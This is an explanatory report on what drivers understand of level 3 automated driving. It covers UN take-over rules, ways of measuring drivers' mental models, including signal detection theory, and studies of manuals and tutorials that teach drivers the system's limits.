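# What drivers understand of level 3 automated driving, and how manuals, videos and simulator training affect their take-over decisions

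## What does a level 3 car leave its driver to decide?

A level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway. The driver may read or watch a film meanwhile, but must take over when the car signals. Carmakers describe the conditions in manuals, and researchers have also tried briefings, videos and simulator practice. In most of these studies, researchers test whether drivers correctly understand what the car cannot do, and whether that understanding changes their decisions at the wheel. The decisions left to the driver depend on how level 3 divides the work between driver and car.

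### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who watches the road and who acts as the fallback when the automation cannot continue.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The car | The driver, at all times | The driver, at any moment |
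| 3 | The car | The car | The driver, normally after a request |
| 4 | The car | The car | The car |

*Level 3 Automated Driving*, a fact sheet from the US carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, states that the driver does not have to monitor the road or supervise the car while the level 3 feature is on, but a licensed driver must stay available. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), from a European taxonomy, reproduces SAE's definition, which covers someone who will respond to the car's requests and also to "evident" failures that force a human to drive. Level 4 assumes no such person, and a level 4 car must guarantee that it can pull over by itself after a failure. A level 3 car may sometimes do so but cannot guarantee it every time, as an interviewee explained in SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021).

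A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers built it to drive, such as types of road, speeds and weather. For example, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the terms of approval for automated lane keeping systems in the countries that apply it. These systems may drive at up to 130 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver can switch the system on only if they are belted in and available to take over, no fault is present, and the road and weather allow it. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system must normally issue a take-over request at once.

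How early the request comes depends on the cause. For something the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there if nobody responds. Roadworks, missing lane markings, a load falling from a lorry and bad weather count as unplanned, and the car must make the request as soon as it detects them. The car keeps driving while it waits for a response. If the driver does not respond, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no earlier than ten seconds after the request starts. It puts on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin this manoeuvre immediately.

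Those ten seconds are not quite the same as the driver's time budget, though people often describe them that way. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the system can no longer drive or a collision would occur. At 110 km/h a car covers about 305 metres in ten seconds and needs roughly another 117 to stop at 4 m/s², and the regulation expects the system still to brake for obstacles over all of that distance. In many experiments, however, the budget runs out at an obstacle or at the limit of what the system can handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that budgets of seven seconds were common, with recommendations ranging from five to fifteen.

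Drivers mostly react sooner than that. Liang and colleagues define take-over time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, though the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The spread matters more than the average because the distributions have a long tail of slow drivers. An earlier request would give these drivers more time, but drivers may read a very early one as a false alarm.

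### One drive into fog, three decisions

United Nations rules require the sensors of a level 3 system approved for 110 km/h to reach at least 110 metres ahead, compared with 46 metres for a system limited to 60 km/h. Fog shortens this range, so the manufacturer must design the car to cope with it. The car may slow down, prevent the system from being switched on, or hand control back to the driver.

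The driver first decides whether to switch the system on, with eyes on the road and plenty of time. Suppose the system is available at the slip road, where there is only a thin mist, but the forecast gives dense fog in a valley 20 kilometres ahead. The car has checked the current conditions at the slip road, and the regulation does not require it to consult a forecast. Switching on would give the driver about eleven minutes for email, with a fair chance that a take-over request would interrupt at the worst point of the journey.

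When the fog thickens in the valley, the car slows and issues a take-over request. The dashboard shows a pair of hands and a steering wheel, with a chime or a vibration, and any film on the car's screen stops. The signal must become more insistent within four seconds. The driver still has to decide whether to take the wheel now, finish the email first, or dismiss the warning as wrong because the road looks passable. How the driver takes over also matters, because pressing the brake slows the car but does not switch the automation off unless the driver is also holding the wheel. Researchers measure take-over performance, which is how quickly and smoothly the driver does all this, far more often than they measure the decision behind it.

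The driver may take over at any time, even if the car has not requested it. The standards allow for this. A definition in Standardland's *Level 3 ADS* lists a request, a system failure "or other reasons" as grounds for intervening. Suppose the driver looks up from an email to find that the fog has thickened and only a lorry's tail lights are visible, but the car has made no request. The car may have slowed enough, and its sensors may reach further than the driver's eyes, or the fog may have degraded a sensor in a way that the car's self-checks have missed. The view through the windscreen is the same in both cases. To choose well, the driver has to rely on the instruments and on a mental model, which is the driver's beliefs about how the system works and when it will fail.

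### Two ways to be wrong

The driver in the fog can miss a take-over that was necessary or make one that was not.

What happens when a driver fails to take over depends on whether the car requested it. If it did, the car stops, but where it stops varies by system. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) compared the three systems then on the market. The Mercedes-Benz system stopped in its own lane, put on its hazard lights and called the emergency services. BMW's also stopped in its lane, while Honda's could move to the outermost lane or the shoulder where the road had one. Stopping in a live lane in fog is a poor outcome, though better than driving on without being able to see. If the car made no request, it may not stop at all, and may crash because it keeps driving when it is no longer able to do so safely.

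An unnecessary take-over is often harmless. The driver loses some reading time and, if it happens a lot, much of the benefit of the system they paid for. But it can also put someone who was just answering email in control of the car in fog that the automation was handling. Hua and colleagues cite a 2014 simulator study in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation disengaged, and up to 40 seconds to regain stable control. Part of that delay came from the unpredictable timing of the disengagement, so the figures are not a fair estimate for drivers who choose when to take over. Even so, these drivers probably drive worse in the first few seconds than they do later.

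Missed and unnecessary take-overs trade off against each other. A driver who takes over at the first sign of mist will rarely miss a necessary take-over in fog, while one who always waits for a request will never make this kind of unnecessary take-over. A lesson that only makes drivers nervous reduces misses but increases unnecessary take-overs, whereas teaching them which fog the system can handle should reduce both. Researchers can't distinguish these effects if they count only the misses.

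### If the request always comes in time, why know the limits?

If a level 3 car is meant to detect its own limits and give the driver time to respond, why should the driver have to learn those limits?

One view is that the driver should not have to decide when to take over. Under the United Nations rules, the system must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand back control. It must also keep checking that the driver is available, and at least two signs, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, must each have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a take-over request. SAE's table of roles, which a law firm reproduces in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, likewise makes the system responsible for working out whether it is about to exceed its limits. The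 interviewee in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering went further, saying that it makes no sense to hand over in an emergency, so the car has to manage every time-critical situation first and hand over afterwards. On this view, a driver needs to be awake, in the seat and able to recognise the take-over request. A driver who keeps comparing the weather with a list of limits is supervising the car, which is the driver's role at level 2.

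The other answer is that the design works better when the driver knows the system's limits. Hua and colleagues describe a take-over as a series of steps in which the driver notices the signal, makes sense of the situation, decides, gets hands and feet ready, and acts. Knowing what might have caused the signal could shorten the middle steps. It could also make the signal more credible. If drivers tend to dismiss early requests as false alarms, a driver who knows that fog is one of the system's limits has a reason to believe a request that arrives while the road still looks clear.

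Drivers' knowledge also affects when they switch the system on and what they do while it is running. The system can block activation in fog, but only the driver knows that the route drops into a foggy valley, or that he or she slept badly. Hua and colleagues report that drivers who misunderstand what the system can do can come to believe that sleeping or leaving the seat is acceptable. A camera will detect some of this behaviour, but only after it has begun.

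A level 3 system can also fail silently, reaching a limit without issuing a take-over request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation acknowledges that in rare situations, such as a mechanical failure of the vehicle, the driver may have to take over without one. SAE's definition also leaves the driver to notice some "evident" failures unaided. And because a request is due only "upon detection", the system won't issue one for a problem it doesn't detect. Public records don't show how often this happens. Hua and colleagues found no Mercedes or BMW level 3 system in US crash reports up to June 2025, but this is weak evidence that silent failures are rare, because BMW sold its system only in Germany and the Mercedes one worked only in motorway jams in two states.

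Silent failure may not be the best reason for teaching drivers the system's limits, although it is the most alarming. Knowing that dense fog stops the sensors from working helps only a driver who looks up and sees the fog, and drivers using level 3 don't have to look up. The argument is stronger for activation, when the driver is already watching the road, and for responding to a take-over request, when the signal calls for attention. Experiments are needed to show how much knowledge improves any of these decisions.

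### Level 3 on the road in late 2026

Few people can make these decisions in their own car at the end of 2026. The three systems that Hua and colleagues compared in August 2025 were all for traffic jams on divided highways: Honda's in Japan, up to about 50 km/h, which could also hand back control when the weather changed; BMW's Personal Pilot L3 in Germany, up to 60 km/h; and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in Germany, California and Nevada. Germany had raised Drive Pilot's approved speed to 95 km/h at the end of 2024, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, but Mercedes left the option out of its revised S-Class. BMW dropped its own system from the 7 Series facelift of April 2026, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand. In the United States, Fortune (2024) had described Drive Pilot as limited to daytime, heavy traffic and particular freeways. Mercedes withdrew it there in January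 2026, temporarily according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. China, by contrast, approved its first two models in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025). Changan's may drive itself in a single lane in congestion, at up to 50 km/h, on selected roads in Chongqing, and Arcfox's at up to 80 km/h on designated highways in Beijing; both approvals are for controlled pilots, not retail sale, according to Particle.news' *Changan Deepal Gets China's First L3 Number Plate*. Volkswagen's permit in Hefei covers only testing, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). So does the permit that BYD announced on 2 December 2026, for speeds up to 120 km/h; a BYD executive has said that commercial level 3 could arrive in 2028,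 according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

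## What is a driver's mental model, and how can its accuracy be measured?

A driver who looks up from an email into thickening fog uses a mental model of the car to predict what it will do next. In the account that psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed in the early 1980s, people carry a working representation of some part of the world and use it to draw inferences, predict events and choose what to do. Automation researchers adopted a narrower version of this idea. In *An Online-Survey on User Expectations and Mental Model of Automated Driving*, Metz, Wörle and Neukum (2024) use a definition that covers a person's knowledge of what a system is for, its form and function, and its present and future states.

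The beliefs in a driver's mental model can be false, so "knowledge" is a loose term for them. A driver who thinks the sensors work in any fog still has a mental model and will act on it.

### What an accurate model contains

Researchers often sort these beliefs into three categories from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*. Purpose is what the designers built the system to do, process is how it works, and performance is what it can do and how reliably. Lee and See wanted to explain what people base their trust in a machine on, but the categories describe the machine equally well.

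In *Automated Lane Keep assist System*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Shivankar (2021) used them to outline the ideal mental model of a level 3 motorway system limited to 60 km/h. The table below follows that outline and adds details from the United Nations rules and from the car that Shivankar simulated.

| Part of the model | What the driver should believe |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The system drives in slow motorway traffic so that the driver can do something else. The driver need not watch the road, but must stay awake, belted in and able to take over. |
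| Process | The car reads the lane markings and the traffic with its sensors, so anything that blinds them can end the automated drive. The driver has to switch the system on. The car checks its own limits and issues a take-over request when it detects one, but it may know nothing of the weather further along the route. |
| Performance | The system keeps its lane and its distance at up to 60 km/h, and brakes by itself if another car cuts in. It copes with fog as long as visibility is at least 50 metres. After a request the driver normally has ten seconds before the car begins to stop. In rare cases the system may reach a limit without making a request. |

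Some of this differs between cars. The 50-metre threshold, for example, is specific to Shivankar's simulated car. A driver who changes cars can therefore have a mental model that is accurate for the old car but not for the new one.

Most of the table is declarative knowledge, meaning facts about the system. A driver also needs procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to operate the system, for instance how to switch it on and how to take back control. Strategic knowledge is knowing when to use the system and when to take over. A driver who knows every limit in the table could still lack strategic knowledge and start a film two kilometres before the exit, or switch the system on when fog is forecast in the next valley.

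### Learned from description, learned in use

People have beliefs about automated cars long before they drive one. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception’s Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, credits Seppelt and Victor with dividing the mental model in two for this reason. Drivers first build a general model of the system's basic purpose and rules from sources such as manuals and advertising. They then develop an applied model by using the system in particular conditions, which in turn changes the general model. Shivankar links the general model to declarative knowledge and the applied model to procedural knowledge. This is slightly too simple, because drivers can also learn facts from experience, such as how the car behaves in a bend.

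Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2024), in *From Concept to Action*, add a conceptual model, the complete and precise description of the car, against which the accuracy of a driver's mental model can be measured. They also use "applied model" differently, to mean what the driver perceives and understands of the present situation and expects to happen next. This difference affects measurement because a researcher can ask about accumulated experience after the drive, but by then the driver's grasp of a particular moment is gone.

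Novakazi adds an account of where the beliefs come from, based on four studies: a survey of about 2,000 drivers in four countries, a seven-month record of 132 cars with 12 follow-up interviews, and two road studies in Wizard-of-Oz cars, where a hidden driver makes the car seem automated to the participant. Only one of the four studies, with 16 novices in Gothenburg, included level 3.

Novakazi found that the drivers organised their beliefs around three questions rather than levels of automation: when can I use the system, what does the car do, and what do I do? Their answers covered 11 topics, including road type, the driver's own tiredness and who is responsible. The answers also affected one another. For instance, drivers who believe they are allowed to hand over the driving come to expect more of the car.

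Novakazi identifies six influences on these answers. Four are present before the drive: preconceptions, previous experience, trust and a sense of how safe the system is. The other two arise during the drive: how the car moves and what its displays, sounds and vibrations convey. Preconceptions can be very specific. One Gothenburg participant wanted to try the system in the city after reading that it worked well there, although the system was a prototype that existed only for the study. Another reasonably judged it a very good system after the car slowed smoothly to let a vehicle merge, although a human was controlling the car at the time.

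In Novakazi's account, drivers keep their mental model while the car behaves as expected and revise it when something new happens. Driving on clear days therefore won't correct a driver's mistaken belief that the car can handle any fog, and may reinforce it. Drivers can also underestimate what the car can do. Many of the Gothenburg participants struggled to see why the car had two automated modes, and thought that they had to supervise it in both.

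One researcher coded all this material, though colleagues reviewed the interpretations. The synthesis is useful for identifying what drivers think about, but it does not measure how often they are right or which of the six influences matters most.

### What questionnaires catch

Researchers are still studying how to measure drivers' understanding. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2024), an American research body, ran an experiment on how different types of measure relate to drivers' understanding of driver assistance.

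The simplest way to measure a driver's mental model is to ask them to accept or reject a list of statements. Metz and colleagues gave 211 members of a German test-driver panel one of two short official descriptions of level 3, then asked them to judge 12 statements and rate their confidence in each answer. Nearly everyone knew that the car asks the driver to take over if the system fails, and that automation does not entitle them to drink more alcohol. But when asked whether the system switches itself on once the conditions are right, they did about as well as if they had guessed. Participants were more confident on average when they were correct, but some may still have been confident in wrong answers.

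A questionnaire also needs an answer key, which is hard to write for level 3 because some correct answers depend on the system. Metz and colleagues therefore treated the answers on a further 12 points, mostly driving situations, as expectations. For example, 85% expected automatic lane changes, which only some level 3 designs can make. One of the scored statements was that drivers need to recognise for themselves when the conditions for automated driving no longer hold. Marking the answers to it requires a judgement about whether level 3 drivers should have to know the limits at all. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a more basic error in *Do I have it?*, which is that many drivers misjudge their own car's automation.

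Shivankar used a questionnaire to test whether training had an effect. Of the 14 drivers who provided usable data, seven read brief slides that mentioned bad weather and system failure as limits. The other seven read detailed slides that also explained how the car would behave in bends, at roadworks and in emergencies, with animations of different fog densities. All 14 then used a simulator on three consecutive days, completing a normal drive, a foggy drive that stayed within the system's limits, a drive with two take-over requests and a drive with emergency braking. As a side task, they looked for the largest circle on a tablet and tapped that side of the screen. They answered the same 12 questions 15 times in all, and their answers were scored from 0 to 1.

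According to Shivankar, the detailed group scored 5.5 percentage points higher than the other group after the training and 6.5 points higher after the last drive. The 5.5 seems to be an arithmetic error, because the group averages after training, 0.732 and 0.794, are 6.2 points apart. So the gap barely changed over the three days. With seven people in a group, one or two unusual drivers could produce a gap of this size. In the drive with take-over requests, which is most relevant to a level 3 driver's job, the groups' scores did not differ reliably (p = 0.29).

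Another problem is that the marking rewards caution as well as accuracy, though that may be sensible if the aim is safety. Drivers who said they had "9–12 seconds" to respond to a take-over request earned the full seven points, while those who thought they had no time at all earned three and those who thought they had 12 to 16 seconds earned one. The marking is also inconsistent. Shivankar's list of questions gives braking as the correct response to a request, and braking was the only response the simulator allowed, yet the scoring table awards five points for braking and seven for steering and braking.

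The drivers' behaviour is also hard to interpret. The detailed group braked sooner and harder at the first take-over request, but the brief group did so at the second. The detailed group also worked more slowly on the tablet, at 0.73 taps a second against the brief group's 0.96. Shivankar counts this as better awareness of the road, assuming that anyone who was not tapping was looking outside. But a level 3 driver does not have to look outside, so someone who understood the system perfectly might well have tapped faster.

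### Scenes, glances and spoken thoughts

A scenario test comes closer to a real decision. The researcher shows drivers a stretch of road and asks, "Can the system drive here?", as Matsuo and colleagues did with 13 scenarios. Drivers then have to apply a limit to a specific case, which is harder than agreeing that fog is a limit. But drivers know from the question that something in the scene may matter, and they have time to look for it and no other task, such as writing an email, to distract them. A good score therefore shows that drivers can recognise a limit when prompted, but not that they would notice it on the road.

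Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth propose a way to compare the two kinds of model in the same person. Before the drive, participants would set out their understanding of the system with a structured mapping technique. The researchers would then pause the simulator just before the car changes between manual driving, level 2 and level 3, and test what the driver has noticed and understood, and what they expect next. They would also record eye movements and driving. The researchers had not yet tested this plan when they published it. One difficulty is that after a pause or two, drivers may start preparing for the next questions.

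Eye movements don't show whether a driver understands the system. Metz and colleagues cite test-track studies of a level 2 system in which 28% of participants crashed into an object even though eye tracking showed that they were looking at it. Some explained afterwards that they had not realised they needed to act, and others had assumed that the car would deal with it.

Asking drivers to think aloud is the most direct way to learn about such expectations. It can show that a driver took the correct action for the wrong reason, which counting correct actions cannot show. But drivers may think harder than usual when they have to explain themselves, and they may have little to report about quick, habitual responses.

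### What driving assessors look for

Licensing authorities may one day have to pass or fail people on their use of level 3, so they need a standard as well as a measure. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) looked for a standard by putting eight professional assessors in the user's place. The assessors train driving examiners at the Dutch licensing agency. Each sat at a dummy steering wheel in the back of a Renault Espace, facing live video of the road, while a professional driver behind a partition drove through real traffic jams. The researchers had told the assessors that this was a Wizard-of-Oz car. The assessors thought aloud for a little over an hour on average.

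A language model sorted the transcripts into themes, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings. From these themes Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that a competent user should:

- check the mirrors, the blind spots and the road ahead as soon as a take-over request comes;
- look for the reason for the request, because avoiding a hazard calls for different priorities from simply carrying on in the lane;
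- take over unprompted when the automation disrupts other traffic, for instance by leaving a large gap;
- confirm which mode the car is in after every change, and handle the controls reliably.

Searching for the reason behind a take-over request comes closest to a test of the mental model. In this experiment, though, the answer could not always be checked, because the experimenters could issue some requests at random. One assessor who saw nothing wrong supposed that the traffic lights had caused the request, and another wondered about a motorcyclist. Such guesses show that the driver is reasoning about the system, but an examiner needs to know the true cause to judge whether the reasoning is correct.

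The assessors also took over 43 times without any request, often because they wanted to keep up with the traffic or avoid annoying the people behind, so not all of these take-overs were judgements about the system's limits. The number also depended on who ran the session, since some experimenters let situations such as a widening gap develop further than others did.

The whole proposal is based on continuous monitoring, which is the driver's job at level 2. The assessors kept this up even when the car was driving. One attributed it to professional habit, and another admitted that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. Bazilinskyy and colleagues defend monitoring as a standard for the driving test, where candidates should show that they can supervise the car before they are allowed to stop supervising it. That is reasonable for licensing, but it is a seriously flawed measure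 of understanding, because a driver who reads a book in the correct belief that level 3 allows it would lose marks. A Dutch driving test, at about 30 minutes, is also too short to show whether anyone's attention lasts through a long automated drive.

### Counting take-overs

Drivers' decisions matter most, but observing them is not enough to measure a mental model, because two drivers can make the same decision for different reasons. In fog, one takes over because visibility has dropped below what the sensors need, and another because fog is frightening. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty, can help to tell such drivers apart. In *Assessing Drivers’ Mental Model of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Signal Detection*, Huang, Yan and He (2023) explored its use for driver assistance because earlier studies had used different percentage-correct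 scores, which made their results hard to compare.

In an invented example, two drivers each go through 20 simulator scenes without any take-over request. In ten scenes the system is about to fail and the driver needs to take over, and in the other ten the system can handle the situation.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over when necessary | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Takes over when unnecessary | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
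| Sensitivity (d′) | about 0.59 | about 1.10 |
| Response bias (c) | about −0.55 | about 0.29 |

The theory assumes that each scene gives the driver an impression of danger, and that the driver takes over when the impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. Sensitivity measures how well the driver distinguishes scenes that need a take-over from scenes that do not. It is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of scene. Response bias is the position of the threshold. In this example, a negative value means that the driver leans towards taking over, and a positive value towards leaving the system driving.

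To calculate them, a researcher converts each proportion into a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. The z-scores for 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 are 0.842, 0.253 and −0.842. With H for the proportion of necessary take-overs that the driver makes and F for the proportion of scenes in which the driver takes over unnecessarily:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

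For driver A, d′ is 0.842 − 0.253, or about 0.59, and c is −½ × (0.842 + 0.253), or about −0.55. For driver B, d′ is 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10, and c is −½ × (0.253 − 0.842), or about 0.29.

The percentage of correct decisions would also put B ahead here, with 14 correct to A's 12, but that depends on the mix of scenes. If 18 of the 20 scenes had needed a take-over and each driver had taken over at the same rate in each type of scene, A would have averaged 76% correct and B 62%. Their sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) would not have changed. These two measures also distinguish a lesson that only makes drivers nervous, which lowers c, from one that teaches them the limits, which raises d′.

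Twenty scenes are too few to compare two real drivers reliably. The standard error of each sensitivity figure is about 0.6, larger than the difference between the drivers, so a researcher would need many more scenes, or averages over many drivers. B's greater sensitivity does not make B the safer driver, since B misses four necessary take-overs and A misses only two. If the figures are taken at face value, A catches more of the dangers but understands the system's limits less well, so a count of successful take-overs cannot measure understanding.

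## What are drivers told today, and do manuals teach them the system's limits?

Drivers of a level 3 car depend on its manufacturer to tell them the system's limits, because these differ between cars. A driving instructor can explain what drivers generally have to do in a level 3 car, but may not know that one system works only up to 60 km/h and another up to 95 km/h. Regulators therefore leave manufacturers to explain most of the details.

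### What manufacturers must tell drivers

Under the United Nations rules, a manufacturer applying for approval must file a short information document, which becomes part of the approval. Two entries concern users. One is a model of the information the manufacturer will give them, including what the driver is expected to do while the system is within its operational design domain and when it leaves that domain. The other is the relevant extract from the owner's manual.

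The manufacturer must tell the approval authority much more than this, including every type of situation in which the car will issue a take-over request. The entry on user information does not require that drivers receive the same list, or that anyone provide evidence that drivers understand what they are given. However, the manufacturer's safety analysis must consider foreseeable misuse and misunderstanding by the driver, and the rules list testing with real users as one possible way to validate the system's safety, alongside simulation and road tests.

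The rules are more exact about what the car must display during a drive. For instance, if a driver tries to switch the system on when it is unavailable, the car must indicate this at least visually. The text is still changing. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, proposed a supplement in July 2026, but it mainly concerns traffic rules and consultation between national authorities.

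In August 2020 the British government asked how drivers should learn what these systems can and cannot do. The Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021) summarises the 186 responses, 104 from individuals and 82 from organisations. Of the 152 respondents who commented on driver education, just over a quarter proposed compulsory training and more than a fifth wanted to add the subject to new drivers' training. Several objected that a national course would not suit systems with different capabilities. Some suggested that the car should provide the training and activate the system only for drivers who had completed it. A few wanted drivers to have practical experience, though others pointed out that this would be hard to arrange because the systems work only in limited conditions, such as traffic jams.

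Respondents also raised the problem of drivers who never meet a salesperson, such as people who rent a car or buy it second-hand, and of owners whose car gains a new function through a software update. Many doubted that manufacturers would provide accurate enough information, and wanted the government to make sure that advertising did not mislead buyers.

These were the opinions of people who chose to respond, so they do not show which kind of education works. The Department for Transport promised to work with manufacturers to give drivers accurate information in advertising, at the dealership and once they are using the car. It also promised to consider education and publicity campaigns with its agencies and the industry. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that drivers must be properly educated about the technology's limitations and their own responsibilities.

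In spring 2021 the UK government consulted on new wording for the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, among other changes in *Rules on safe use of automated vehicles on GB roads*. According to the draft text reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells, drivers would have to stay in a position to take control, and should not leave the driving seat or become too distracted to respond. They were to follow the manufacturer's instructions about when to switch the system on. A driver wondering whether to use it in mist would therefore have to know what the manufacturer had written.

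The British procedure for listing a car as self-driving, set out in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, requires manufacturers to explain how they tell owners and users that they must notify their insurer. If a software update adds the system to a car that is already registered, manufacturers must also explain how they tell the keeper that they must update its registration record. This information matters for liability but does not help drivers decide when to take over.

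### Who reads the manual?

Hua and colleagues write that manufacturers design level 3 systems assuming that drivers understand how they work, but that real behaviour often contradicts this. They cite a 2019 Dutch Safety Board report that listed drivers' misunderstanding of these systems and the adequacy of driver training among the unresolved problems.

The owner's manual is the traditional way to teach drivers about the system, and in principle every user has access to it. However, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, warn that fewer than half of users will read it, and many of those may only skim it. Their figure comes from a 2002 study of product manuals, which is weak evidence about people who buy a level 3 car today. Buyers who paid extra for the system may be keener to read about it, though people who borrow or rent the car are probably less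 keen.

Forster and colleagues note that a car manual can be 500 pages long, and even a willing reader has to find the automation among the technical data and maintenance instructions. Manuals also tend to describe each button and symbol separately, so the reader has to work out how to combine them for a task such as switching from level 2 to level 3 at 120 km/h.

### A four-page manual put to the test

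Forster and colleagues, who worked at BMW and Chemnitz University of Technology, tested whether a manual helps people who do read it. Their 24 participants were all BMW employees, 18 men and six women, with an average age of 34. They randomly assigned eight participants to each of three groups and gave everyone up to ten minutes to study the material.

All three groups received a basic description of the automated level 2 and level 3 modes in a simulated BMW 5 Series, which explained what the car does and what the driver has to do in each. One group received only this description.

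The second group also read a four-page manual in the style of BMW's existing ones, with short sentences, lists, pictures of the buttons and separate boxes for important points. It explained how to switch each mode on and off and the conditions in which each would work.

The third group completed an interactive tutorial in PowerPoint instead of reading the manual. It had seven tasks, such as switching from manual driving to level 3, each with four possible answers. After a wrong answer, the participant saw what would have happened and tried again. The tutorial ended only when the participant had solved every task.

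In the simulated car, the driver could switch on level 3 only if the system was available on that stretch of road, the speed was below 130 km/h and the car was well positioned in its lane. Level 2 had no such restrictions. Before driving, participants rated statements about these conditions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), once for each level. The researchers analysed four statements, all of which were true of level 3 (best answer 7) and false of level 2 (best answer 1).

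The table gives the average rating in each group, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Statement | Basic description only | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 3 (correct answer 7)** | | | |
| There is a speed limit for activation | 4.0 (2.5–5.4) | 6.3 (4.8–7.0) | 6.1 (4.8–7.0) |
| Lane keeping matters for activation | 3.5 (2.6–4.5) | 5.0 (3.5–6.4) | 6.0 (5.5–6.5) |
| The car displays whether the system is available | 6.0 (5.0–6.8) | 6.0 (4.8–7.0) | 6.5 (6.2–6.9) |
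| The system is unavailable on some road sections | 3.9 (2.6–5.1) | 6.4 (5.1–7.0) | 5.4 (4.4–6.4) |
| **Level 2 (correct answer 1)** | | | |
| There is a speed limit for activation | 5.0 (4.0–5.8) | 2.6 (1.1–4.1) | 2.6 (1.6–3.8) |
| Lane keeping matters for activation | 3.8 (2.9–4.2) | 3.9 (2.4–5.5) | 5.0 (3.9–6.0) |
| The car displays whether the system is available | 6.8 (6.5–7.0) | 4.4 (2.9–5.9) | 4.8 (3.3–6.1) |
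| The system is unavailable on some road sections | 5.6 (4.6–6.0) | 2.4 (1.4–3.6) | 4.4 (3.5–5.3) |

Participants who had read the manual were much more likely to know that level 3 had a speed limit and did not work everywhere. The tutorial was about as effective for teaching the speed limit and seemed more effective for lane keeping, perhaps because one of its seven tasks dealt specifically with lane keeping, whereas the manual mentioned it among several paragraphs of other material. Participants in all three groups tended to assume that the car would show when level 3 was available, so the manual and tutorial had little to add on that point.

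The level 2 answers were less accurate. Neither the manual nor the tutorial stated that level 2 lacked these restrictions. Participants had to infer this because restrictions were mentioned only for level 3, and many did not. On lane keeping, the tutorial group's average was further from the correct answer than that of the group given only the basic description, although Forster and colleagues did not consider the difference statistically reliable. These participants may have learned the rule for level 3 and applied it to both modes. A manual for a car with several modes should therefore state both where a limit applies and where it does not.

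After a short practice drive, participants drove for about 20 minutes on a simulated three-lane motorway. A recorded voice told them when to switch modes, and the experimenter rated how well they did it. A score of 1 meant they switched quickly and without problems, 3 meant they made minor errors or paused for a long time, and 5 meant they needed help.

| Switch | Basic description only | Manual | Tutorial |
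|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving to level 3 | 3.5 (3.0–3.9) | 1.9 (1.3–2.6) | 3.0 (2.5–3.5) |
| Manual driving to level 2 | 3.4 (2.6–4.0) | 1.9 (1.3–2.6) | 1.9 (1.4–2.4) |
| Level 2 to level 3 | 2.9 (2.1–3.5) | 2.6 (1.9–3.4) | 1.4 (1.0–2.1) |
| Level 3 to level 2 | 2.8 (2.1–3.5) | 3.0 (2.5–3.5) | 2.9 (2.1–3.6) |

The manual clearly helped participants switch on either mode from manual driving. Forster and colleagues report that the tutorial also helped with both switches. For level 3, however, the tutorial group averaged 3.0, not far from the 3.5 of the group given only the basic description, and the intervals overlap too much to support that claim. The tutorial group did best at switching from level 2 to level 3, which is odd because the tutorial had three tasks on switching to level 3 from manual driving and only two on switching to it from level 2. Participants may have learned from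 earlier switches during the drive, or the difference may be partly chance.

With only eight people in each group, any of the results could well be due to chance. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that their method of comparing confidence intervals is recommended for groups of at least ten. They calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the eight answers, which for such a small group makes them about a fifth narrower than the standard formula would. The experimenter's ratings also depended partly on judgement, and the researchers recommend that future studies use several raters who do not know which group a participant is in.

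For six of the eight statements, both the manual group and the tutorial group were closer to the correct answer than the group with only the basic description. This pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. A short manual probably teaches facts about a level 3 system to people who read it.

But these facts were quite shallow. A participant could correctly agree that the system was unavailable on some road sections without being able to name one, or that it had a speed limit without knowing what it was. The car also enforced all of these conditions itself. If a driver presses the level 3 button at 140 km/h, the system does not switch on. Not knowing the rule therefore cannot lead the driver to use level 3 above its speed limit, but it is still a nuisance, and may be dangerous if the driver looks down at the buttons for too long while steering.

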